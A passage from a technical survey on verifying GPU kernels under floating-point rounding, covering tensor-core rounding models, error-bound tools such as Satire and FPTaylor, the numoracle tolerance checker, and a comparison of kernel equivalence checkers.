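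Another feature was discovered only because a GitHub user reported a mismatch. When the running total is zero and every product is extremely small, the core doesn't lower the exponent it uses for alignment below a fixed limit, 2^-132 on Ampere and 2^-133 on Hopper. The steps published in *MMA-Sim* omit this limit, although that model had matched the hardware on more than a million random inputs per instruction.

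Both models are therefore supported by testing, not proof. Khattak and Mikaitis found no further mismatches in tests with up to 100 million random inputs, but 16 pairs of FP8 numbers alone allow about 10^77 combinations.

A bit-level proof about PTX would also have to specify the GPU and the exact instruction. On the H100, one PTX instruction for FP8 uses the native circuits and keeps 13 digits. Another converts the inputs to fp16 and adds them in two interleaved groups, so it can return different bits. AMD's chips need their own definitions, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends Khattak and Mikaitis's software to cover them. Xie and colleagues found that AMD's CDNA2 generation adds fp16 products in pairs, while CDNA3 lines up several products and adds them in one step. In one of their examples, 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 in fp16 mode, NVIDIA's tensor cores return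 0, but CDNA3 returns −0.25 because it rounds the small negative number down.

The checker in *Taming Bitwise Behavior* needs far less detail. It assumes that a tensor core adds all the fp16 products in an instruction exactly and rounds once. The later models contradict this, since the core drops digits before it adds. But to compare two kernels that issue the same instructions on the same values, the checker only needs the instruction to return the same bits each time. Similarly, Browne and colleagues only need `expf` to return the same bits each time.

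## Satire and other tools that bound rounding error

An error bound is a limit on how far a computed result can be from the exact one. Unlike a bit-level proof, a single bound can cover every order of addition. Numerical analysts have long derived such bounds by hand, and tools such as Satire now derive them automatically for whole programs.

### A bound for dot products

Rounding-error bounds start from the standard model of rounding, in which each operation, unless it overflows, returns its exact result times 1 + e, where e is at most the unit roundoff u in size. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds a second error term for multiplication and division, at most 2^-150 in fp32, to cover results very close to zero. Additions don't need this term because they are exact in that range.

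A matrix multiplication computes each output entry as a dot product, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. The program rounds each product once, and the product then goes through at most n − 1 additions, however the program groups them. In the computed result, each xᵢyᵢ therefore carries at most n factors of the form 1 + e. Together these factors differ from 1 by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is at most nu/(1 − nu) if nu is less than 1. Adding up the terms gives the classical worst-case bound:

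|computed − exact| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

For n = 4,096 in fp32, nu is 2^12 · 2^-24 = 2^-12, so the factor is about 2.4 × 10^-4. Some inputs nearly reach this bound. If the first product is 2^24 and the other 4,095 are 1, adding from left to right in fp32 loses every 1 and returns 2^24. The error is 4,095, and the bound is about 4,098.

With a bf16 running total, u is 2^-8 and nu is 16, so the formula no longer applies. Murray instead uses (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is valid for any n, but here it comes to about 8.6 million, too large to be useful. The actual error can also be very large. If all 4,096 products are 1, the running total stops at 256, just as an fp16 total stops at 2,048.

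### When errors cancel

The worst case requires nearly all the rounding errors to point the same way. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of n, like the distance covered in a random walk. Shi restates a bound of this kind that Higham and Mary published in 2019. For any chosen λ, the factor in front of the sum is at most

exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1, or roughly λ√n·u,

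with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). For n = 4,096 in fp32 and λ = 7, the factor is 2.7 × 10^-5, a ninth of the worst case, and the bound fails with a probability of at most about two in ten million. With a bf16 running total the factor is about 5, which is still useless.

Higham and Mary assume that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a square-root bound without assuming independence. Later work assumes only that each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were.

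But rounding is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same errors. Shi considers the assumption plausible when the inputs vary in their last digits and notes that it fails on structured inputs, such as tensors of identical values. It also fails in the example with 2^24 and 4,095 ones, where every addition loses exactly 1 and the total error is nine times what the probabilistic bound allows. Tensor cores that truncate instead of rounding to nearest also produce errors with a nonzero mean.

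Some newer tools treat the inputs as random. According to *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026), PrAn was the first to compute error bounds for a given distribution of inputs. Probabilistic bounds cannot establish equivalence within a bound, because equivalence must hold on every valid input.

### Intervals and Taylor forms

For programs without a textbook formula, a tool has to track the errors from one operation to the next. Most of these tools need the range of each input.

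Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, can help bound the rounding error of x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. Both x and 1 − x lie in [0, 1], so it puts their product in [0, 1] as well. The subtraction has an error of at most u, which stays at most u after multiplication by x. The multiplication adds its own error of at most u, so the total is at most 2u (ignoring a u² term).

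This overestimates the product, which never exceeds 1/4, because interval arithmetic treats x and 1 − x as unrelated numbers that could both be 1.

Affine arithmetic preserves some of the connection between x and 1 − x by writing them as 0.5 + 0.5t and 0.5 − 0.5t, where t lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting x from itself then gives exactly 0, while interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Multiplying x by 1 − x produces a t² term, which affine arithmetic replaces with a new, unrelated unknown. It therefore puts x(1 − x) in [0, 0.5], which is tighter than the interval result, but the upper bound is still twice the true maximum. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* lists Gappa and Daisy among the tools that analyze errors with abstractions such as intervals and affine forms.

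FPTaylor keeps the error as a formula for longer. In the example, the computed result is

x(1 − x)(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) = x(1 − x) + x(1 − x)e₁ + x(1 − x)e₂ + x(1 − x)e₁e₂

The last term is at most u²/4. The two before it add up to at most 2x(1 − x)u, and an optimizer searches the whole range of x for the maximum of this expression, which is u/2 at x = 1/2. The bound is therefore a quarter of the one from interval arithmetic. In a larger program, the factor in front of each e is a derivative, and the whole formula is a Taylor expansion.

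The optimizer can also use interval arithmetic, but on small pieces of the range. If it splits [0, 1] in half, the upper limit for x(1 − x) on each half is 0.5. Using quarters lowers the overall limit to 0.375, and further splitting brings it as close to the true maximum of 0.25 as desired.

### Error bounds as types

*Numerical Fuzz* (2024) introduces NumFuzz, a language in which the type of a function includes a bound on the function's relative rounding error. The type of x·y + z has the bound 2u if the program rounds twice and u if it uses a fused multiply-add.

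The type checker combines these bounds when one function calls another. For the polynomial a₀ + x(a₁ + a₂x), two fused multiply-adds give a bound of 2u. If each input already has an error of up to u, the bound rises to 7u. The three coefficients add u each, and x adds 2u because the polynomial contains x².

A function can also require a certain accuracy from the functions it uses. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) gives the example of a program that needs 2^x with a relative error of at most 2.17 × 10^-19. The type checker rejects an implementation whose error bound is 1.11 × 10^-16.

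Kellison's second language, Bean, bounds the backward error, the smallest change to the inputs that would make the computed answer exact. For a dot product, a relative change in each xᵢ of at most nu/(1 − nu) is enough, by the argument above.

The error analysis in *Numerical Fuzz* covers only positive numbers, so it cannot handle cancellation, in which a small relative error becomes a large one. This restriction excludes most matrix multiplications in neural networks, because the weights have both signs. The analysis also assumes that nothing overflows or underflows and that rounding never changes which branch a program takes.

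### How Satire scales

*SATIRE* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) describes the latest version of a tool that first appeared in 2020. The user supplies a range for each input and the formulas to analyze, which may contain branches but not loops.

Satire represents the program as a graph of operations. For each operation, it multiplies the exact result by u to get the error the operation can introduce. It then multiplies this error by the derivative of the output with respect to that operation's result, which measures how strongly the error affects the output. An optimizer finds the largest sum of these products over the input ranges.

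FPTaylor does something similar but repeats an operation's error term for every path from that operation to the output. In a simulation of heat flow where each value depends on three values from the previous time step, ten steps create 3^10 = 59,049 paths. Satire goes backward through the graph once and adds up the derivatives before multiplying by the error. Neural network training computes gradients the same way, but with numbers instead of formulas.

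Satire also simplifies formulas before it passes them to the optimizer. One test program, dqmom, adds three terms that each contain w·(a/w)·(a/w), with a and w between 0.00001 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 10^10 for this product, because it treats every w as a separate number. Simplifying the product to a²/w lowers the limit to 10^5. Satire simplifies only the optimizer's copy of the formula, so the analysis still includes the program's own roundings.

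*An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* (Das, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) reports the results in the table, which are for the 2020 version of Satire. Each observed error is the largest found across a million random inputs, so the true worst case may be higher.

| Program | Operators | Satire's bound | FPTaylor's bound | Largest observed error | Seconds (Satire / FPTaylor) |
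|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jetEngine | 35 | 2.9 × 10^-8 | 7.1 × 10^-8 | 1.6 × 10^-12 | 2.0 / 0.8 |
| kepler2 | 43 | 3.2 × 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^-12 | 3.5 × 10^-13 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| dqmom | 35 | 9.7 × 10^-10 | 6.9 × 10^-5 | 3.3 × 10^-13 | 0.2 / 0.6 |
| Heat flow, 10 steps | 442 | 6.1 × 10^-15 | none | 5.5 × 10^-16 | 2.1 / failed |
| Fourier transform, 1,024 points | 43,000 | 7.8 × 10^-13 | none | 6.2 × 10^-15 | 180 / failed |

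On the heat-flow program, FPTaylor spent about eight hours generating its formula, and its optimizer then failed. On FPTaylor's own collection of small programs, Satire was 4.5 times as fast on average and gave tighter bounds for more than half of them. FPTaylor still does much better on some, such as doppler2, where its bound is almost 300 times as tight as Satire's. Both tools can also greatly overestimate the error, as they do on jetEngine.

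For very large programs, Satire can replace part of the graph with a new variable that has a fixed range and a fixed error. This shortens the formulas but loses the connection between that part and the rest of the program. The resulting bound is often only slightly looser. For a Fourier transform of 4,096 points, the analysis time fell from 47 minutes to just over one, and the bound rose by 11%.

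### Mixed precision

The 2025 version of Satire can analyze programs that use several number formats. When a program converts a value to a less precise format, Satire adds a term for the conversion error, which Volta ignores. It adds no such term for conversions to a more precise format.

Tirpankar and colleagues analyzed single-precision (fp32) and mixed single- and double-precision versions of the same programs. The times are for the mixed versions.

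| Program | Operators | Bound, single | Bound, mixed | Largest observed error, mixed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, 4,096 points | 393,000 | 7.9 × 10^-3 | 1.5 × 10^-3 | 9.4 × 10^-4 | 65 |
| Advection | 453,000 | 6.4 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-5 | 4.4 × 10^-6 | 272 |
| Matrix multiplication, size 64 | 520,000 | 8.1 × 10^-4 | 5.1 × 10^-4 | 2.7 × 10^-5 | 0.6 |
| Matrix multiplication, size 128 | 4,177,000 | 6.6 × 10^-3 | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 8.3 × 10^-4 | 3.6 |

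The last program is the largest Satire has analyzed, but Satire took far less time on it than on the advection simulation, which has a ninth as many operators. Analysis time evidently depends more on the structure of the formulas than on the number of operators.

Satire can also compare different ways of computing the same thing. For a sum of 1,024 numbers in double precision, the error bound is 2.9 × 10^-11 when the program adds them one by one and 5.7 × 10^-13 when it adds them in pairs, then adds the pair sums, and so on. The standard model predicts this 51-fold difference, because a number goes through about 512 additions on average in the first program and only 10 in the second. In single precision, the published bound is larger for the pairwise program. No explanation is given, but the input ranges were probably different.

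Satire omits all error terms containing u² or higher powers. Das and colleagues argue that these terms matter only when the number of operations times u approaches 1, which takes about 2^53 operations in double precision. When they switched off FPTaylor's analysis of these terms, its bounds on its own test programs did not change. In bf16, however, the product reaches 1 after only 256 operations. For a dot product of length 4,096 with a bf16 running total, omitting the higher terms reduces the factor in the error bound from 8.6 million to 16. Satire's method is therefore unsafe for long calculations in the lowest precisions, and Tirpankar and colleagues tested it only in single and double precision.

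Branches cause a different kind of error, because rounding near a threshold can make a program take the wrong branch. One example program returns 0.1·x₁ if x₁² + x₂² is at most 10, and 0.2·x₂ otherwise. Satire bounds the rounding error within a branch at 6 × 10^-8, but the jump between the two branches can be as large as 0.99. A kernel that selects the k largest scores can also have a jump, but ReLU has none because both of its branches give zero at the threshold.

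### The distance to GPU kernels

None of these tools can read a CUDA or Triton kernel. *Floating-Point Usage on GitHub* (2025) reports that Gappa and FPTaylor have their own input languages and Daisy uses a form of Scala, so someone has to translate even ordinary C code for them.

The required input ranges are a deeper problem because the tensors inside a neural network have no natural limits. A wide range gives a loose bound, and the bound becomes infinite if the range allows a divisor to be zero. This can easily happen in a normalization layer, which divides by a statistic of each row. Satire returned infinite bounds for 2 of its 24 test programs with branches.

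Satire also has to unroll every loop, so each result holds for only one size. The matrix multiplication block that Volta checked contains about 33.5 million operations, eight times as many as Satire's largest program. Such a tool would be more useful for softmax and normalization than for matrix multiplication, which doesn't really need it because the dot-product bound covers any length.

The dot-product bound also covers any order of addition, but Satire analyzes only the order in its input file. If a kernel's threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive, there is no single order to analyze. The user would have to assume the worst one, and the bounds for 1,024 numbers show how much larger that can make the bound.

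Approximate functions add uncertainty. Shi explains that Triton computes an fp32 exponential by multiplying x by log₂e and applying an approximate instruction for powers of 2. Rounding that product once can cause a relative error of about |x|·u in the result, or 80u for x = −80. Triton's fp32 division is also approximate. Satire lets users set the error of each function as a multiple of u, but the reliability of the final bound depends on those settings. Tensor cores would need their own error model. Satire also ignores overflow and the loss of digits near zero, both of which are more likely in 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

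### Combining bounds with a real-number proof

An error bound compares a program with its own exact result, whereas a real-number proof shows that two programs have the same exact result. Together they bound the difference between a kernel and its reference:

|kernel − reference| ≤ |kernel − exact| + |exact − reference|

Suppose two fp32 programs compute a dot product of length 4,096 but add the products in different orders. Each result is within 2.4 × 10^-4 times the sum of the absolute products of the exact value, so the two results differ by at most twice that. If every product is 1, they can differ by about 2 in a result of 4,096. If one program then stores its result in bf16, that rounding can introduce a further error of up to 16, much more than the fp32 difference.

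The combination can also expose a loss of precision that a real-number proof misses. Volta would accept a kernel that keeps its running total in fp16, but for 4,096 terms nu is 2, so the worst-case formula gives no bound. Driscoll and colleagues' objection to worst-case bounds still applies when large products cancel, because the bound can then exceed the answer.

Murray has built a working example of this combination for a related problem. A robustness certificate for an image classifier guarantees that changing an image by at most a distance ε cannot change the predicted class. The usual proof is about exact arithmetic. It computes the margin by which the winning class leads another class and shows that a change of size ε can reduce this margin by at most L·ε, for some constant L. Murray requires, for every other class,

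computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ bounds the rounding error for the original image and E₂ bounds it for every image within distance ε. A separate check first rules out overflow. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that performs the checks is unverified Python code.

To show why the extra terms matter, Murray altered a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The change added a million to every value in the last hidden layer, then subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost perfectly. In fp32, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the digits after the decimal point.

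The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier based on exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same search found no such cases in the unaltered network. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the search had disproved, and on most of the unaltered fp32 networks it certified almost as many correctly classified images as the exact-arithmetic method. In fp16, certification was infeasible because the error bounds became too large.

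## numoracle: computing how much error a kernel is allowed

A tolerance that suits one input can be far too strict or too loose for another. Shi measured this for the backward pass of RMSNorm, which computes the layer's gradients during training. On normally distributed inputs in bf16, emulated correct kernels passed with atol and rtol both set to 0.00625. On rows with a mean square close to zero, they needed 0.125, 20 times as much, because dividing by the root of a tiny mean square magnifies every rounding error. A tolerance of 0.125 would prevent false alarms on both kinds of row but hide many faults on ordinary ones.

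The reference also causes false alarms, because most tests run it in the kernel's own number format, where it can be less accurate than the kernel. A kernel from Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of Triton kernels for training, returned 0.00146484 for one gradient. A 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, but the bf16 PyTorch reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances therefore flagged the correct kernel, and they flagged 404 of 1,680 correct Liger runs (24%) in total.

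These defaults do not follow a simple rule. The blogger drisspg (2025) found that PyTorch's relative tolerances are between 2 and 22 times the unit roundoff for the 16-bit and 32-bit formats, and could not explain why. Many projects set their own tolerances. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosen tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tighten them. One Liger test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

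### What benchmark tests miss

Mutation analysis scores a test by the share of mutants it catches. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) applied it to KernelBench in *Measuring the Checker*. They made 10,303 mutants of correct CUDA kernels and kept the 7,384 for which they had found a valid input that exposes the fault. KernelBench's test, which uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 10^-2, missed 16.9% of these mutants. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 27.8% of synchronization faults and 78.6% of precision faults. KernelBench-Verified's extra inputs raised the detection rate by 4.0 percentage points, and its tighter tolerance added another 4.5.

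Harsher inputs catch more faults but can also make correct kernels fail. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel's error past the tolerance. Du and colleagues also reconstructed the random testing method from Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). Their version rejected correct kernels 107 times, although Sarkar's own experiments had raised no false alarms. For two of KernelBench's 50 model architectures, even PyTorch's fp32 result differs from a 64-bit calculation by more than the tolerance, so the test is not a fair check of any fp32 kernel.

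*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. Five random inputs missed 77 of 616 mutants known to behave differently from the original. In a separate experiment, their most extensive test suite caught all ten planted bugs but also flagged 7 of 16 correct kernels.

### The set of legal outputs

numoracle, which Shi released in October 2026, avoids fixed tolerances by computing a separate limit for every output entry from the actual input. It is still a test, so a pass applies only to the inputs that the user ran. It does not read the kernel's code. The user supplies a reference program with a precision plan.

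An implementation is correct if it performs the planned roundings and no others, except that a fused multiply-add may skip the rounding of a product. The implementation may add numbers in any order. The legal set for a given input is the set of outputs that correct implementations can produce. For the fp32 sum of 2^24, 1 and 1, the legal outputs are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2.

The plan has to match the kernel, and even a simple operation can have several plans. According to a comment in vLLM's RMSNorm code, Llama models round the normalized row to 16 bits before multiplying it by the layer's weights, while Gemma models round only after the multiplication.

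### One entry of an RMSNorm

Shi gives a reference for the Llama version of RMSNorm. Each output entry is w·x/√(ms + ε), where x is the input entry, w its weight and ms the mean square of the row. The small constant ε, often 10^-6, prevents division by zero. The plan for a bf16 kernel has five steps:

1. Square the entries of the row and add them up in fp32.
2. Divide by the number of entries in fp32, using Triton's approximate division.
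3. Add ε and take the reciprocal square root in fp32.
4. Multiply x by the result and round to bf16.
5. Multiply by w and round to bf16.

numoracle carries out these steps on shadow values. A shadow value contains the exact result, as closely as 64-bit arithmetic can compute it, and a record of the errors a correct kernel could have made up to that point. The record lists the maximum size of each rounding error and the operation that caused it. It also has a fixed allowance for other errors, such as those of approximate functions.

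Suppose a row of 1,024 entries has a mean square of 2, and one entry has x = 2.125 and w = 2. The exact output is 2 × 2.125/√2, or about 3.0052. The fp32 steps can change this by at most about 0.003%, so the two bf16 roundings matter most. Step 4 rounds 1.5026, with an error of at most 2^-8 × 1.5026, or 0.0059. The weight doubles this to 0.0117. The final rounding can add about 0.0117 more, so the bound is about 0.0235.

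Near 3, bf16 numbers are 0.015625 apart, so three of them lie within the bound: 2.984375, 3 and 3.015625. A further test, the rounding-interval check, rules out 2.984375. Just before the final rounding, a correct kernel's value must lie between 2.9935 and 3.0169, which round to 3 and 3.015625. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a correct kernel can only output 3 or 3.015625.

A correct kernel returns 3 here. With 3 as the reference result, PyTorch's default test would accept seven bf16 numbers, from 2.953125 to 3.046875. Under Gemma's plan, which omits the rounding in step 4, numoracle would accept only 3. A user who chose the wrong plan could get false alarms or miss faults.

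### Combining many errors

Adding up the maximum errors works well for two roundings but gives a loose bound for thousands. numoracle therefore also uses the probabilistic argument that random errors partly cancel. Its bound for each output entry is

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

D is the fixed allowance, W is the sum of the maximum rounding errors and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. N is the number of output entries in the kernel call, and δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. When N is a million and δ is 10^-6, λ is about 7.7. In the RMSNorm example, λR is larger than W, so numoracle uses W.

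Errors with a common cause do not cancel, so numoracle adds them directly when it computes R. Shi gives the example of a kernel that rounds 1 + 3·2^-9 to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result and adds up the products. The rounding adds 2^-9 to every product, so the total is too large by exactly 8. A formula that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject the correct kernel. numoracle tracks where each error came from and allows 17.1.

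### What the guarantee says

Shi proves that numoracle is "δ-sound", meaning that under a stated model of rounding, the probability that numoracle rejects any entry of the kernel's output is at most δ for every input and every implementation that follows the plan. Shi's experiments use δ = 10^-6.

This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that numoracle catches any particular fault, since a test that accepted every output would also be δ-sound.

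The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- Each rounding error is at most half the gap between neighboring numbers and averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were.
- Mathematical functions and tensor cores stay within the errors that numoracle allows for them.
- All values stay finite, and every divisor, logarithm and root stays within its valid range. If numoracle cannot confirm this, it reports the result as inconclusive.
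- numoracle's own 64-bit calculations are accurate enough. Shi compared samples with 100-digit arithmetic and found the differences well within the margin.

To check the second assumption, Shi ran calibration tests on each GPU. The tests confirmed the tensor cores' bias toward zero, so numoracle puts the resulting errors in the fixed allowance. In one stress test, the error on an A100 exceeded an early version of this allowance by up to 97%. Shi then adopted a larger allowance, which covered all 240 configurations in that test.

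The probability in the guarantee also comes from the model. Actual rounding is deterministic, so a correct kernel that fails once on an input will normally fail on it again.

For example, numoracle's default formula would reject a correct left-to-right fp32 sum of 2^24 and 4,095 ones, because it allows an error of only about 360 and the actual error is 4,095. A fixed-input mode uses W, which is just large enough here, instead of the smaller of W and λR. This mode never rejects a correct implementation if the other assumptions hold, because it does not assume that errors average to zero.

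The wider bounds can hide faults. In Shi's CPU experiments, fixed-input mode made the bounds for low-precision matrix multiplication 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide, and those for cross-entropy, a common loss function, 4.4 times as wide. The mode made little difference for most of the GPU kernels in the main experiments, because final rounding accounts for most of their bounds.

### False alarms and mutants

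Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from Liger, vLLM and Unsloth, another training library. They include normalizations, activation functions, rotary embeddings, cross-entropy and vLLM's kernels for Mamba2, an alternative to the Transformer. In the main experiments, each of two GPUs, an RTX PRO 6000 and an A100, did 3,960 runs of correct kernels and 30,000 runs of variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size. numoracle raised no false alarms on either GPU.

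To measure how well checks detect bugs, Shi made mutants that drop a conversion to fp32, add a rounding, lower the precision of a running total or constant, truncate instead of rounding, misplace ε or shift a boundary by one. Shi then removed the mutants that crashed or never changed the output, which left 124. A check catches a mutant if it rejects the mutant and accepts the correct kernel on the same input.

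The table gives the RTX PRO 6000 results. One of the fixed tests uses a formula that adjusts the tolerance to the number formats and the length of the sums. Developers have proposed this formula for AMD's aiter library.

| Check | Correct Liger runs flagged | Correct Unsloth runs flagged | Correct vLLM runs flagged | Mutants caught (of 124) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 116 |
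| Formula for AMD's aiter | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 10^-2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% | 59 |

The libraries' own tests do not cover every number format, which puts them at a disadvantage. On the inputs they do cover, numoracle caught 106 mutants and they caught 77. numoracle did especially well on stores that truncate, catching all 11 such mutants in Liger, while no fixed test caught more than three.

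numoracle's checks take a median of 83 times as long as the kernel, but that is still only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the RTX PRO 6000. The references for Liger's kernels are 10 to 29 lines long. The one for Mamba2 takes 145 lines, including helper functions.

### Could better tuning save fixed tolerances?

Shi also tuned tolerances for each operator and number format. The best tolerances, chosen with full knowledge of the correct runs and the mutants, caught 52 of Liger's 53 mutants without a false alarm on the main inputs, while numoracle caught 50. But on rows with a mean square or variance near ε, the same tolerances flagged 70% of correct runs. numoracle flagged no correct runs there and caught all 22 mutants that had an effect on those rows.

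Developers do not know that when they write a test, so Shi tried 400 methods of setting tolerances from a separate set of ordinary inputs. Of the methods that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of Liger inputs, none caught more than 31 of the 53 mutants.

Another approach learns the tolerance from past errors. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) sets it to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest errors in correct runs. In Sarkar's data, this raised the share of faulty runs caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, with 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs. When Shi calibrated tolerances this way before the main experiments, the resulting tolerances flagged 23% to 54% of later correct runs, depending on the setup.

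Tuned tolerances also fail when the inputs change. Shi ran the kernels on inputs that were heavy-tailed, spanned a very wide range of magnitudes, had rows with a large common offset, or were close to zero. The tolerances had been tuned to give at most 1% false alarms on Liger's earlier inputs, with similar limits for the other libraries. They flagged about 30% of correct runs on the inputs with the wide range or the large offset. numoracle raised no false alarms in 17,016 runs per GPU, but its final version was inconclusive for 634 of them, all runs of fp16 activation functions for which it could not rule out overflow.

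### Nine historical bugs

Mutants may not resemble the mistakes people make, so Shi also replayed nine real code changes from the three libraries. numoracle detected the fault in eight of them and accepted all the corrected versions.

One bug made vLLM's Mamba2 kernel read from the wrong memory location when a new text sequence with a saved state started partway through a chunk. vLLM's test used a tolerance of 0.5 for most chunk sizes and compared only one channel of the output. numoracle flagged the faulty kernel in all 120 runs. The first fix left a related fault, which remained until a later release. numoracle flagged the partly fixed kernel in 83 of 90 runs and did not flag the fully corrected one in any run.

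numoracle was less reliable at detecting a fault in a Liger kernel that kept an intermediate result in 16 bits. It caught the fault on 128 of 200 inputs on the RTX PRO 6000 and on 86 on the A100, where its allowance for tensor cores is wider. The ninth change added a rounding step to match the results of Hugging Face's implementation. numoracle did not reject the old version because it was more accurate than the new one.

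### The eight mutants that escaped

Three of the mutants that numoracle missed put ε in the wrong place. For example, a kernel might compute 1/√ms + ε instead of 1/√(ms + ε). With ε = 10^-6 and a mean square of 1, the two formulas give 1.000001 and 0.9999995. Rounding to bf16 or fp16 normally hides a difference that small. If the mean square is also 10^-6, they give about 1,000 and 707, so the mutant's output is 41% too large. numoracle caught all three mutants on rows with a mean square or variance between ε/4 and 4ε.

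In fp32, numoracle could in principle have caught the three mutants on ordinary rows too. Their largest errors were typically 5 to 13 times those of the correct kernel, but reached at most 52% of the bound because Shi's allowances for approximate functions are generous. All three exceeded PyTorch's default tolerances on some fp32 inputs. A fourth mutant, which adds a rounding to Liger's cross-entropy, also stayed within the bound.

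Another missed mutant makes Unsloth's rotary embedding more accurate. The last three are vLLM kernels with the same largest error as the correct kernel.

### The single-run limit

Tightening a test's limits can catch faults that were missed because the limits were too wide, but it cannot catch a faulty kernel that happens to return an output a correct kernel could have returned.

Suppose a check accepts every legal output, and a faulty kernel returns a legal output on some input. Some correct implementation returns the same output on that input, by the definition of the legal set. The check receives the same input and output in both cases, so it accepts the faulty kernel just as it accepts the correct implementation.

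For example, a kernel that should add three numbers but omits the last returns 2^24 for the inputs 2^24, 1 and 1. A correct kernel that adds from left to right also returns 2^24, so no such check can reject the faulty kernel on this input. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the faulty kernel returns 3 instead of 6, which exposes the mistake.

The limit applies to both accidental and deliberate faults, but only to checks that judge a kernel by its output on one input. Volta would reject the faulty sum because the sum's formula lacks a term. A test can also detect more faults by checking intermediate results. Two of Shi's cross-entropy mutants could not be detected from the average loss, but numoracle caught them when the kernel returned a separate loss for each row.

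numoracle's default mode may reject some legal outputs, as in the sum of 2^24 and 4,095 ones, so the proof covers only its fixed-input mode. Shi therefore does not claim that the eight missed mutants would escape every possible check.

### Why pooling many runs is not a simple remedy

A fault repeats on every run, while random rounding errors tend to cancel, so averaging the errors over many inputs might expose faults too small to detect in a single run. Two of the missed vLLM mutants look like good candidates because they truncate their results, and their errors leaned toward zero in 95–97% of runs.

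But correct kernels also have biases. In Shi's experiments, Unsloth's correct gradient for rotary embeddings deviated from the exact value in the same direction on every run. The errors of correct normalization kernels were in the same direction in 56–64% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from symmetric errors. A pooled test that rejected every consistent bias would reject these kernels too.

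Kernels in regular use can have biases that make training fail. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to FlashAttention in bf16, where the rounding errors in one step are mostly negative and build up. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) attributes another failure, late in training, to a conversion to bf16 in FlashAttention-3's backward pass. A kernel can have such a bias even if it performs exactly the roundings in its plan.

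A pooled test would therefore need a limit on how biased a correct kernel may be, and that limit would depend on the kernel, its precision plan, the GPU and the inputs. Shi leaves such tests to future work.

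## Which handwritten kernels can be checked today

The hardware features a kernel uses mostly determine which checkers can handle it. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) is the newest checker and covers the most production code. It compares PTX with a PyTorch reference and supports the asynchronous features of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Wu and colleagues tried it on 189 configurations, each a kernel with fixed shapes and launch settings, from 12 libraries and compilers. SentryWard verified 105, flagged 64 for possible faults and could not handle 17. It failed to prove two more equivalent to their references, and both computed wrong results on some inputs. The remaining configuration exhausted the analysis budget.

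The table compares SentryWard with the other tools for kernels. numoracle is a test and the others attempt proofs.

| Tool | Reads | Reference | Notion of equivalence | Inputs and outputs covered | Human work per kernel | Cost per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | PTX | another GPU kernel | real-number | all inputs, one block's outputs | write the reference kernel | under 3 minutes |
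| SentryWard | PTX | PyTorch | real-number | all inputs, all outputs | state facts about indices read from data | median 15 seconds |
| Dirigo | CUDA mixed with PyTorch | PyTorch | real-number, some approximations allowed | all inputs, as many outputs as time permits | none | minutes for a few outputs, up to years for all |
| Gimlet's checker | PyTorch, Triton | PyTorch | real-number | all inputs, all outputs | none | – |
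| ProofWright | CUDA | PyTorch | same formula in Rocq | all inputs, all outputs | prepare the kernel, compare annotations by hand | about 3 minutes for the safety proof |
| LARK | PTX, CUDA, HIP | PyTorch | real-number | all inputs, all outputs | rewrite production kernels, review each reference once | about $73 with GLM 5.3 |
| Browne and colleagues | a subset of CUDA | PyTorch | bitwise | all inputs, all outputs | none | about 18–28 minutes |
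| numoracle | any kernel that runs | program with a precision plan | within a bound | tested inputs, all outputs | write 10–145 lines of reference | milliseconds |

### Shapes, branches and addresses

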